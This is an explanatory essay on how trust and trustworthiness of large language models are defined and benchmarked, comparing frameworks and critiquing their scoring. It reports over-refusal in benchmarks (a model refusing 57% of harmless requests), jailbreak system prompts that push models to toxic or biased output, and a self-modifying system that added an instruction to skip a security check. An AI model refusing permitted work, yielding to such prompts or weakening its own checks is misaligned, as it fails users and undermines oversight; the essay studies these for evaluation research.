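# Transparency, explainability and reliability as dimensions of trustworthiness in large language models

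## What does it mean to call a language model trustworthy?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and generates new text by repeating this prediction. Developers usually train it further to work as an assistant that responds to questions or as an agent that carries out tasks with other software. Calling an LLM trustworthy means that its properties justify depending on it for a particular use. Researchers divide trustworthiness into dimensions, which are properties they can discuss and test separately. Three common dimensions are transparency (whether people can find out about the system), explainability (whether people can get an understandable account of why it produced an output) and reliability (whether it consistently performs as it should).

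Relying on an LLM is risky largely because its output is fluent. The same process produces true and false sentences, in the same assured prose. People who are bluffing often hesitate or become vague, and listeners learn to notice, but LLM output may contain no such clue. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) describes how LLM output can mislead someone making a decision. A model may present false statements as fact (hallucination), repeat the user's opinion (sycophancy), or give reasons that differ from what produced the output (unfaithful reasoning). The paper adds that a human-like presentation can lead users to overestimate what the model can do. It covers models of GPT-4's generation, which today's systems far outperform, but readers still can't tell from how a sentence sounds whether it is true.

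### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose someone going away for a week asks a neighbour to feed the cat and give it its pills. Trust is the owner's attitude, a willingness to depend on the neighbour while knowing that the cat could go hungry. Trustworthiness is a fact about the neighbour, namely whether they will turn up and are able to give the cat its pills. Reliance is the owner's act of handing over the key and leaving. One of these is often present without another. An owner may trust a charming neighbour who forgets, doubt a conscientious one, or, with nobody else to ask, hand the key to a neighbour they don't trust at all.

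People's trust in a machine can also differ from their reliance on it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that many other factors can influence. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) points out that people may also use an AI service they don't fully trust if they feel they have no alternative. Heavy use of a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its users trust it, and even weaker evidence that it deserves their trust.

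Scholars disagree about how much the word "trust" should cover. Dietz and Den Hartog (2006), in *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations*, count the belief, the decision and the risky act as three parts of trust, whereas Lee and See exclude the act. The disagreement matters for anyone who designs a questionnaire, but it does not change what trustworthiness means, since Dietz and Den Hartog also say that trustworthiness is a quality of the trusted party and trusting is something the other party does.

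### Ability, benevolence and integrity

LLM researchers often borrow their account of trust from management studies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to the trustor, and accepts this vulnerability whether or not monitoring or control is possible. Their model was meant for workplaces, and they warned that its propositions might not apply in other settings. LLM researchers have nevertheless adopted the definition. In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) traced six of the 18 definitions they collected back to this article.

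Mayer and colleagues explain why one person trusts another by three characteristics:

- **Ability** is the set of skills that gives a party influence within a specific domain. A firm may trust an analyst with figures and still not let them telephone an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the trustor believes that the other party wants to do them good, profit aside.
- **Integrity** is the trustor's perception that the other party sticks to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who faithfully pursues profit at any cost has integrity only in the eyes of people who accept that principle.

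Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A senior manager may be brilliant and honest but have no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to the manager. Mayer and colleagues add the trustor's general propensity to trust, which differs from person to person. In their model, trust is an attitude, and a person acts on it by taking a risk only when their level of trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The outcome affects how the person next judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

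Work that borrows this model of trust often overlooks that it describes perceptions. Benevolence and integrity are defined as things the trustor believes about the other party, and the article's diagram labels all three characteristics as factors of *perceived* trustworthiness. The model therefore predicts whom people will trust, but doesn't address whether they are right to. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of LLM help for people seeking government benefits, keeps to the original sense and treats competence, integrity and benevolence as perceptions that shape users' trust. A paper that lists the same three words as what *makes* a language model trustworthy is making a claim about the system rather than about users' beliefs, often without acknowledging the change.

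Dietz and Den Hartog added a fourth attribute, predictability, by which they mean consistent and regular behaviour. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues credit the addition to a recent paper on LLMs, but it dates from 2006. Mayer and colleagues had already considered predictability and thought it insufficient for trust. Their example is a boss who always "shoots the messenger". The boss is predictable, and for that reason nobody brings the boss bad news. The two positions are compatible, because predictability can be necessary for trust without being sufficient.

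Researchers have not settled where reliability belongs among the bases of trust. Mishra named it as one of four bases, but Mayer and colleagues later placed it under integrity. Lee and See placed it under performance, their counterpart of ability, while Dietz and Den Hartog cited Mishra in support of a separate category for predictability. Papers that build on "Mayer's model" can therefore mean different things by a reliable system.

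### Can anyone trust a machine?

Benevolence is hard to attribute to a machine. A neighbour who feeds a cat can want it to be well, but a feeder on a timer cannot, so if the feeder jams, it fails the owner without betraying anyone. Some critics conclude that people can only *rely* on machines, that trusting them is a category mistake, and that the phrase "trustworthy AI" treats software as a person. The 1995 article gives them some support. It defines trust as applying to a party whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition", and says that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues reviewed one paper that warns that talk of benevolence risks anthropomorphising technology, and another that criticises the terms "trustworthy AI" and "ethical AI" because they can humanise AI. They think the criticism is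 valid, since people design these systems to carry out the aims of people and organisations.

Because Mayer's definition uses the word "perceives", a user who believes a chatbot has intentions, even mistakenly, meets the condition and so trusts it in Mayer's sense. Lee and See cite a good deal of research in which people responded socially to computers, much as they would to human collaborators. The objection therefore works better as a claim that trust in LLMs may rest on a mistake, since it can't show that such trust doesn't happen.

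The usual reply is to define trustworthiness without reference to motives. Toreini and colleagues call machine-learning systems trustworthy if they have properties that justify placing trust in them. Climbers call a rope trustworthy on much the same grounds, without attributing goodwill to it. A critic can object that this definition still contains the word "trust", and that if trust in a machine is a category mistake, no property could justify it. Replacing "trust" with "dependence" avoids this objection. A system is then trustworthy for a given use when its properties justify depending on it for that use, whether or not anyone does.

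Other writers keep benevolence but attribute it to the people and companies behind a technology, who have motives, rather than to the technology itself. Lee and See turn ability, integrity and benevolence into performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers developed it). *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) uses the term "intention benevolence" for the benevolence behind the creation of the technology. It is fair to ask whether the manufacturer of the cat feeder skimped on the motor. Similarly, one might ask whether an LLM's developer built it to inform users or to keep them talking. Tests of the model alone would not answer that question, so on this view part of the justification for depending on an LLM lies outside the software.

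Psychologists and information-systems researchers mostly study trust as an attitude, by surveying people, observing their behavior and asking what makes them trust. Computer scientists and standards bodies mostly study trustworthiness as a property of the system, by testing systems and specifying what they should do. Trust and trustworthiness can change independently. A friendlier tone could raise users' trust without removing any errors, and users could remain just as wary after a developer halved the error rate. Exchange between the two research traditions has made the terms less clear. Khati and colleagues (2025) reviewed 88 papers and surveyed 25 experts for *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, and reported that software engineers who study LLMs still lack clear concepts of trust, distrust and trustworthiness.

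### Calibrated trust

A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability, so that calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, which leads to misuse. Points below it represent what they call distrust and later authors call under-trust, which leads to disuse.

Their cases are old, and none involves an LLM, but they show how serious both errors can be. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and missed the benefits of automation. For LLMs in software engineering, Khati and colleagues say that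 excessive trust can lead to security vulnerabilities and too little can stifle innovation.

Trust should do more than match capability on average. Lee and See also ask for *resolution*, meaning that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust, and *specificity*, meaning that trust should reflect the particular function and the particular moment. These criteria are hard to meet with an LLM. The same chat window might summarise a contract well and then invent a court case, so one overall level of trust will be wrong for one task or the other. Developers also replace the model behind the window, and experience with the old version may mislead people about the new one.

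More trust is not in itself an improvement, because a company that persuades people to trust a poor model has made things worse. Experiments are needed to determine whether disclosure and explanations bring users' trust closer to how trustworthy a model is.

### Transparency, explainability and reliability

People need evidence to calibrate their trust. Toreini and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Siau, list three requirements for a technology. It should deliver results within an agreed measure of performance, give users enough information to understand its purpose and set sensible expectations, and allow them to find out how it arrived at a result. These requirements closely match reliability, transparency and explainability. None of them requires the technology to have a motive, which may be one reason they have carried over from people to machines better than benevolence has.

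Many readers turn to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for exact definitions. These appear in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). They differ from the definitions in NIST's earlier draft taxonomy of AI risk (2021) and from common usage in machine learning.

| Term | NIST, 2021 draft | NIST, 2023 | Common sense in machine learning |
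|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance | How far information about the system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it | Availability of information about a system, its making, its limits and its use |
| Explainability | Whether people can easily understand the model's operations | A representation of the mechanisms behind the system's operation | How far people can get an understandable account of why the system produced an output |
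| Interpretability | Whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision | The meaning of the output, given what the system is for | Understanding of a model's internal workings |

In 2021 NIST grouped all three under the ways people perceive AI systems. By 2023 it defined transparency by what information is available, even to people who don't realise they are dealing with an AI system. This moved transparency from the attitude of trust to the property of trustworthiness.

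NIST also gives short definitions, in which transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why". These are easy to remember but imprecise. NIST's own account of transparency also covers training data, design decisions, intended uses and who decided to deploy the system. The other two terms are more confusing, because NIST uses explainability for a system's mechanisms and interpretability for the reasons behind its output, while machine-learning researchers tend to use them the other way round. Many authors use the two interchangeably. The machine-learning sense suits LLMs better, because it separates explanations that a user can read from knowledge of what happens inside the network. An LLM can produce plenty of readable explanations even though researchers lack that knowledge.

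NIST takes its definition of reliability from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness from the two main international standards bodies. It defines an item as reliable if it can perform "as required, without failure" for a stated period under stated conditions. The same document defines accuracy as closeness to the true values, and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances. NIST cites no ISO source for transparency, explainability or interpretability. The reliability definition suits a pump, because everyone can agree on what counts as a failure, but with an LLM somebody first has to decide what "as required" means. NIST also describes reliability as a goal of "overall correctness" in expected use over the system's lifetime, which blurs the ISO distinction between reliability and accuracy.

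These definitions may change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI (superintelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026).

### One question about a dose

Suppose a parent asks an LLM how much fever medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms, and the leaflet allows 15 milligrams per kilogram. The correct answer is 180 milligrams.

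Reliability means that the model outputs 180 every time a parent asks, even after the developer has updated it. A model that outputs 180 in 990 of 1,000 runs and 1,800 in the other ten is 99% accurate, but nobody should use it for this purpose. Average accuracy doesn't show how serious the errors are, so NIST asks that measurement take account of failures that do greater harm. Robustness, a related property, means that the output stays correct when the parent gives the weight in pounds or misspells the medicine.

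Transparency would mean that the developer has published whether it tested the model on dosing questions, which medicines the tests covered, and how often the output was wrong. It would also mean that the parent knows that software wrote the answer and whether the system looked up the current leaflet. NIST recognises that how much information each person needs depends on their role. The parent needs a sentence or two, while a hospital pharmacist considering the model for a ward needs the test report.

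Explainability would give the parent an account of the figure, namely that the leaflet recommends 15 milligrams per kilogram and the child weighs 12 kilograms. The parent can check the multiplication and read the leaflet in the box. But the LLM generated this account too, and the network may have arrived at 180 another way, for instance by reproducing a figure that often appears near the word "toddler" in its training text. The explanation would then be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, but not faithful, because it would not reflect what produced the number. Eigner and Händler listed such unfaithful reasoning among the risks. To find out how the network produced the figure, researchers would have to trace the computation inside it, which is what interpretability research does.

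In this example too, a model can have one of these properties without the others. A model that returns 18 milligrams every time is consistent but not reliable, because reliability means performing "as required" and that dose is wrong. A model whose developer openly reports that one in twenty answers gives a wrong dose is transparent but unreliable. A parent who has read that figure and checks the leaflet before opening the bottle has calibrated trust in a model that is not very trustworthy.

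## Which dimensions do the main frameworks list, and which do they test?

Trustworthiness frameworks from expert groups and standards bodies list transparency, explainability and reliability, or something close to each. Researchers who built tests for LLMs mostly kept the properties they could score, so they left transparency and explainability untested.

Three of the best-known lists cover all kinds of AI. The European Commission's expert group on AI lists seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), and NIST's 2023 framework lists seven characteristics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, draws on both and on documents from the OECD, UNESCO and ISO. It groups 14 dimensions into three layers: what a system should achieve, how its operators manage risk, and how people enforce responsibility for it.

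The other four frameworks concern LLMs and similar models. *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a taxonomy of seven categories. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 600 papers, sets out eight principles and tests 16 models against six of them. Some of the same researchers later extended this work to image generators in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which includes both guidelines and a benchmark (a collection of tests with a scoring rule).

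| Framework | Transparency | Explainability | Reliability | Other headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | A requirement of its own | Part of transparency | Part of "technical robustness and safety", along with accuracy | Human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability |
| NIST, 2023 | "Accountable and transparent" | "Explainable and interpretable" | "Valid and reliable", which covers accuracy and robustness | Safe; secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
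| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | No heading | "Explainability and reasoning" | "Reliability", with robustness separate | Safety; fairness; resistance to misuse; social norms |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | No heading | No heading | Three kinds of robustness | Toxicity; stereotype bias; privacy; machine ethics; fairness |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | A principle, but not tested | No heading; comes up under transparency and accountability | Truthfulness; robustness | Safety; fairness; privacy; machine ethics; accountability (not tested) |
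| Huang and colleagues, 2025 (tests of LLMs only) | Not tested | Not tested | Truthfulness; robustness | Safety; fairness; privacy; machine ethics; advanced AI risk |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | "Transparency and auditability" | "Explainability" | "Validity and reliability", with truthfulness and robustness separate | Privacy; data stewardship; fairness and bias; autonomy and human agency; environmental sustainability; security; safety; accountability and liability; human oversight and contestability |

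### The same word for different things

Reliability is a heading in only three of the seven lists, and what it covers varies. According to Eigner and Händler, Liu and colleagues define it as "generating correct, truthful and consistent output with proper confidence", which combines accuracy, consistency and confidence calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). *LLMs for Multi-Modal Knowledge Extraction and Analysis in Intelligence/Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) uses very similar categories, and lists hallucination, miscalibration and misinformation as typical threats to reliability. Sun and colleagues divide reliability between truthfulness and robustness. These cover most of what people mean by the term, but consistency over repeated use doesn't clearly fit under either.

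The frameworks also define robustness differently. Wang and colleagues include resistance to deliberate attacks. Sun and colleagues say they count such resistance as safety and use "robustness" only for how a model handles ordinary use, such as questions with typing errors or on unfamiliar topics. But their robustness tests include AdvGLUE, a dataset of adversarial attacks. Robustness scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

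The frameworks differ most in where they place explainability. The EU group made it part of transparency, while NIST and Stanford HAI give it its own heading. Sun and colleagues split it between transparency and accountability. They introduce transparency with the example of decision trees, whose reasoning anyone could follow from root to leaf, but define transparency as the amount of information available to people who use the system. They put the idea that an LLM should explain and justify its behaviour under accountability.

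Some researchers treat explainability as a way to check the other properties. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) lists interpretability as one of six categories and uses it to study the other five. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that explanations must support all eight of TrustLLM's principles. On that view, using explanations to check truthfulness or fairness scores matters more than having a separate score for explainability.

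### How TrustLLM turns truthfulness into numbers

Sun and colleagues define truthfulness as the accurate representation of information, facts and results. Nobody can score that directly, so they break it into four problems: misinformation, hallucination, sycophancy, and failure to correct a user's factual mistakes. They write tasks for each problem and choose a dataset, prompt and scoring rule for each task.

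One hallucination task is a multiple-choice quiz with 352 questions. Each prompt contains a question, such as which is the smallest country of at least one square mile, four or five possible answers, and an instruction to return only a letter. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

Free text needs a different method. In one sycophancy test, a user mentions a soft spot for fast food and asks whether it is a public health issue. The dataset supplies one answer that flatters the user and one that doesn't. Software converts these and the model's response into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and the researchers calculate

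score = cos(*r*, *n*) − cos(*r*, *s*)

where *r* is the model's response, *n* the non-sycophantic answer and *s* the sycophantic one. The cosine is higher the more closely two vectors point in the same direction, so a positive score means that the response resembles the independent answer more than the flattering one.

Another sycophancy test uses 120 pairs of opposite opinions. For example, the user says they prefer practical gifts to symbolic ones and asks what the model thinks, then asks again with the preference reversed. ChatGPT judges whether the two responses mean the same thing, and the score is the percentage of pairs where the model's opinion changed. ChatGPT was also one of the 16 models tested, and it ranked first. An independent grader would make the test more convincing, though the overlap doesn't prove that the grading was biased.

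Many of the remaining tasks depend on refusals. A small classifier labels each response as a refusal or an answer, and TrustLLM reports the refusal rate. In eight of its 27 tasks, a higher refusal rate counts as more trustworthy. These include tasks on misuse, private information and moral dilemmas without a clear answer. A model that refused every request would get full marks on all eight, even though it would be useless. One task counters this by penalising refusals of harmless requests. Llama2-7b, a small open model from Meta, refused 57% of them.

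The choice of task can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4 had the best score of all 16 models on the multiple-choice hallucination quiz (83.5%) and on spotting invented content in summaries (76%). On two closely related tasks, where it had to judge whether an answer or a line of dialogue contained invented content, it had the worst scores of all, at 32% and 15%. Random guessing would get about half of these judgements right, so something in the prompts, labels or scoring probably went wrong. Sun and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to the wording of prompts explains differences between the hallucination tasks. The scores are now old, but averaging these four tasks into a "hallucination score" would still give a number that doesn't describe performance on any of them.

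The tests may also partly measure general ability. Sun and colleagues found that their trustworthiness rankings often matched ordinary performance leaderboards, which they read as evidence that trustworthiness and usefulness go together. One would expect the same pattern if many of the tasks were simply reading and reasoning exercises on sensitive subjects. Recognising a stereotype, for example, takes language skill as well as fairness, and a model that does it well could still produce stereotypes.

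### How DecodingTrust adds hostile conditions

Wang and colleagues also turn each perspective into tasks and scores, but they run the tasks under both ordinary and hostile conditions. For toxicity, they start with an existing collection of prompts and estimate the probability that a model will produce toxic text. They then write 33 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. Some versions tell the model to play a role or to say the opposite of what it means. Finally, they add about 1,200 user prompts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated to be more likely to provoke toxic text than the standard ones.

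With ordinary prompts, the probability of toxic output stayed below 32% for both models. It rose to almost 100% with jailbreaking prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training.

The stereotype test has a similar design. Each statement pairs one of 24 demographic groups with one of 16 stereotype topics, such as leadership skills or drug addiction, and the models are asked to agree or disagree. The score is the average rate of agreement. The researchers ran every statement under three system prompts. The first was neutral, the second told the model to disregard its content policy, and the third also told it to be biased against a particular group. Neither model showed strong bias on most topics until given the third prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the biased statements more often than GPT-3.5 did.

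GPT-4 was usually the more trustworthy model on standard benchmarks but the more vulnerable one under jailbreaking. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because it followed all instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. This reversal would not have shown up in a benchmark with only ordinary prompts or in an average over both conditions.

These were the GPT models of March 2023, which have since been replaced, but newer models also do worse under hostile conditions than ordinary ones. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under standard use, but that safety fell for every model tested when testers tried to jailbreak it.

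### Tests that change

A fixed set of test questions becomes less useful over time, because models improve until nearly all of them pass, and developers may train on the questions, intentionally or not. Huang and colleagues therefore built TrustGen, a platform that generates new test cases. One module collects raw material, for instance with an agent that browses the web. Another turns the material into test cases, and a third varies the wording and format so that a model's score depends less on one phrasing.

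In 2024, Sun and colleagues reported in TrustLLM that most open models, which anyone can download, lagged well behind proprietary ones, but in 2025 Huang and colleagues found some open models level with or ahead of the leading proprietary models. Most models in the 2025 study received a fairly high overall score out of 100, though the researchers caution that such a score does not make a model trustworthy in all contexts.

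Changing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time, because a model that scores 80 this year and 85 next year may have improved or may have had easier questions. Testers can deal with this by running old and new models on the same new questions, which takes more test runs but is worth it.

More recent comparisons across many dimensions are scarce. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, such as coding tests, but few publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks. Outsiders can test a model through its public interface, but they usually have less money for testing than the developer and often finish after the next version is out.

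### What a prompt cannot reveal

Sun and colleagues say they left transparency and accountability out of their benchmark because both are hard to benchmark. Neither transparency nor explainability is among Wang and colleagues' eight perspectives or the seven areas in which TrustGen tests LLMs. Stanford HAI lists explainability as its own dimension but reports that nobody has the standardised data to track it over time. It says the same of fairness and privacy, so testing a dimension in a benchmark does not guarantee good data on it.

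Transparency is hard to test with prompts because it's largely a fact about the developer. Suppose two companies offer the same model, but only one publishes its sources of training data and its error rates. Both would get the same score on a test made of prompts because the outputs would be the same, although only one company is transparent. Asking the model how its developer trained it would not help much, since its answer might be false. Sun and colleagues met a version of this problem when Baidu's model ERNIE scored well on trustworthiness, although Baidu had not disclosed the technology responsible.

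Sun and colleagues add that different situations call for different kinds of transparency, and that an evaluation would have to consider why people want the information. The parent and the hospital pharmacist in the earlier example need different documents, and no single score could cover both. Researchers can still measure transparency by marking what companies publish against a checklist, as in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but reviewing documents is very different from testing a model with questions.

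Accountability has the same difficulty, because it concerns who must answer for harm. Sun and colleagues discuss four barriers to it that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, none of which is visible in a model's output. Responsibility is hard to locate when many people build a system; people accept bugs as inevitable; they blame the computer; and companies claim ownership without liability.

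Explainability is harder to test than factual knowledge because testers usually have no answer key. To mark an explanation for faithfulness, they would need to know what in the network produced the output, and for most outputs nobody knows. A human or LLM grader could judge how convincing the explanation is, but that would measure plausibility. Developers who trained against such a benchmark would get models that are better at persuading people, which is worse than having no benchmark. Some researchers have found ways to test faithfulness without an answer key, mostly by altering the input or the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

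The prompt-and-score method measures only part of reliability. Benchmarks can measure how often a model is right, but the ISO definition also covers performance over time. For classification tasks, Sun and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Wang and colleagues fixed the versions of the models they tested so that others could reproduce their results. Both choices are scientifically sound, but they remove variation that ordinary users encounter when the same question gets a different answer later the same day or after an update.

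Systems that modify themselves make this harder still. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that revise their own instructions, memories and tools, and sometimes the procedure they use to make later revisions. It groups the requirements into four themes, and pairs transparency with controllability. Reviewers should be able to find out what changed and why the system accepted the change, and to reverse it. In one experiment the paper describes, contaminated test tasks led a system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further development on clean tests. Users could not have judged these later versions from a good score for the first, and someone would have had to read the record of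 changes to find the cause.

### Averages and weights

A benchmark with six dimensions produces at least six numbers, and people who have to choose a model often want one. The usual method is a weighted sum:

overall score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Each *s* is the score on one dimension, each *w* is that dimension's weight, and the weights add up to 1. A plain average gives every dimension the same weight, which is itself a judgement that a point of privacy is worth as much as a point of robustness.

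*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares small language models using a plain average of four of TrustLLM's six tested dimensions. It leaves out truthfulness and safety, so its "overall" trustworthiness covers neither. The models are older open ones, but the calculation is the same for any model.

Part of the study concerns pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. (A network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and have nothing to do with the weights in the formula.) Wanda and SparseGPT are two methods of choosing which weights to remove. Unstructured pruning can remove them anywhere, while the 4:8 pattern removes at least four in every group of eight. Here are three versions of Gemma-1.1-7B, an open model from Google, with scores in per cent:

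| Dimension | Original | Unstructured, SparseGPT | 4:8, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 82.19 | 81.12 | 74.87 |
| Privacy | 60.13 | 58.40 | 52.70 |
| Robustness | 68.90 | 63.84 | 63.57 |
| Fairness | 44.73 | 38.43 | 54.50 |
| Overall | 63.99 | 60.45 | 61.41 |

The Wanda version scores 0.96 points higher than the SparseGPT version on overall trustworthiness. It leads only on fairness, but that 16.07-point lead outweighs its lower scores on ethics (by 6.25 points), privacy (5.70) and robustness (0.27).

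The order of the two versions depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Fairness counts for 25% in the plain average. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the two versions tie when fairness counts for about 20%, and the SparseGPT version wins below that. With fairness at 15%, the SparseGPT version scores 63.38 and the other scores 62.33.

The fairness score may be misleading. The Wanda version scores almost ten points higher on fairness than the original model, and one severe form of pruning raised the fairness score of Llama-3.1-8B from 36.03 to 72.04 while lowering its robustness from 71.62 to 47.27. Pruning only removes parts of a network, so it is unlikely to have made these models fairer. The scoring rules are a likelier explanation. In one TrustLLM fairness task, the model predicts people's salaries and scores well if its predictions have no statistical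 link with attributes such as sex. A model that guessed at random would therefore appear perfectly fair.

Overall scores can also mislead the researchers who calculate them. Lin and colleagues also studied quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Larger models compressed this way had better overall scores than models that were small from the start. But one of the small models, SmolLM2, scored 48.59% on privacy, while all three compressed versions of the larger model in that comparison scored between 39% and 41%. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the compressed models do better on every dimension of trustworthiness.

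### Who should set the weights?

*Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025), a study from TU Dortmund and Gazi University, bases its weights on expert judgement. Seven specialists in computer science and statistics compared fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety in pairs. They could express their judgements in words, which the researchers recorded as ranges on a scale from 0 to 6. For example, if an expert said that fairness was of "at least medium importance" relative to robustness, the range was 3 to 6. For each pair, the researchers averaged the lower and upper ends of the ranges separately, which gave 2.86 and 5.00 for fairness against robustness. They then calculated a midpoint for each dimension and scaled the midpoints so that the weights added up to 1. Fairness received the highest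 weight and explainability the lowest.

The same experts then rated seven models from 1 to 10 on each dimension. GPT-4o came first with a weighted score of 6.77, and GPT-3.5 came second with 5.82. Aksoy and colleagues checked the ranking with 11 sets of weights, including equal weights and sets in which a single dimension counted for 90% or 99%, and GPT-4o came first with all of them. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the ranking is of historical interest only.

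The check offers limited reassurance because it varied the weights but not the ratings, which are the opinions of seven experts, not test results. The experts rated GPT-3.5, from 2022, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. They may have had good reasons, or they may have known GPT-3.5 better. In their conclusion, Aksoy and colleagues describe the subject of the study as "perceived trust". The ranking therefore mostly measures the experts' attitudes and is weaker evidence of whether the models deserved trust. It includes explainability, which the benchmarks leave out, but relies on opinion instead of measuring it.

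There is still a good case for composite scores. Aksoy and colleagues object that the large benchmarks report results one dimension at a time and leave readers to combine them. A hospital that needs one model has to weigh privacy against robustness, and others can check and dispute its reasoning only if it writes the weights down. Composite scores also let readers follow many models over several years without a page of figures for each.

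The main argument against a weighted sum is that a strength in one dimension can offset a failure in another. DeepSeek V3 averaged 3.00 out of 10 for safety in the Dortmund study, which Aksoy and colleagues considered a serious concern for high-stakes use, yet it still ranked above Mistral Large 2. A model's fairness would not make wrong doses acceptable to a pharmacist. The dimensions are also measured in different units. TrustLLM alone uses accuracy, refusal rates, correlations and p-values, and a ten-point gain means something different in each. Stanford HAI adds that training that improves one dimension can worsen another, as when gains in privacy reduce fairness or gains in safety reduce accuracy, and that no framework exists for deciding such trade-offs.

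A buyer can set a minimum score for each dimension that matters, discard every model that falls below one, and use a weighted score only to choose among the rest. The minimums and weights should depend on the planned use, since a model that writes advertisements can fail in different ways from one that answers questions about medicines. A general trustworthiness score is not tied to a particular use, so there is no sound basis for choosing its weights. The separate scores for each dimension are more informative, and anyone who publishes a combined score should publish them with it.

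## How strong is the evidence that transparency, explainability and reliability come up most often?

The evidence that transparency, explainability and reliability come up most often is limited. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues based this ranking on 18 short table entries, and in a recount of the printed table, reliability comes first and explainability is far behind. Larger reviews support a looser claim, that transparency is at or near the top of most lists if explainability counts as part of it. Where reliability ranks depends mostly on whether the reviewers gave it a category.

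### From 2,006 publications to 18 entries

Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues carried out a bibliometric analysis, a statistical study of publications using counts, keywords and citations. On 21 February 2025 they searched Web of Science, a large index of research, for peer-reviewed papers in English from 2019 onwards. The search covered each paper's title, abstract and keywords, which together had to include "large language model", "LLM", "generative AI" or "genAI", and also a word beginning with "trust" or "ethic". The database generates some of these keywords from the titles of the works a paper cites, so a paper could qualify because of its reference list.

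After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, the researchers had 2,006 publications. They read only the 68 (3.4%) whose abstracts contained a word beginning with "trust". That is surprisingly few, given that "trust" was one of the two subject words in the search. Most of the 2,006 presumably matched the other word, "ethic", instead. From the 68 papers, the researchers drew 18 entries on the meaning of trust or trustworthiness and listed related terms beside each one.

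The ranking is based on how often those terms were mentioned. Transparency came first with 12 mentions, followed by explainability and reliability with 9 each, ethics and privacy with 6 each, and fairness and "responsible" with 5 each. The study covers 2,006 publications, but this ranking, its best-known result, describes fewer than 1% of them.

The researchers also analysed keywords across all 2,006 papers and got a different result. The most prominent keywords among ethical issues were privacy, ethics and bias. The search terms included "ethics", which favoured that keyword, but they did not include privacy or bias. The keywords are a better guide than the 18 entries to what the papers discuss.

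With only 18 entries, small differences in the count mean little, and explainability and reliability lead ethics and privacy by just three mentions. If the entries were a random sample, a term that appeared in nine of them could plausibly appear in 26% to 74% of all such definitions. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

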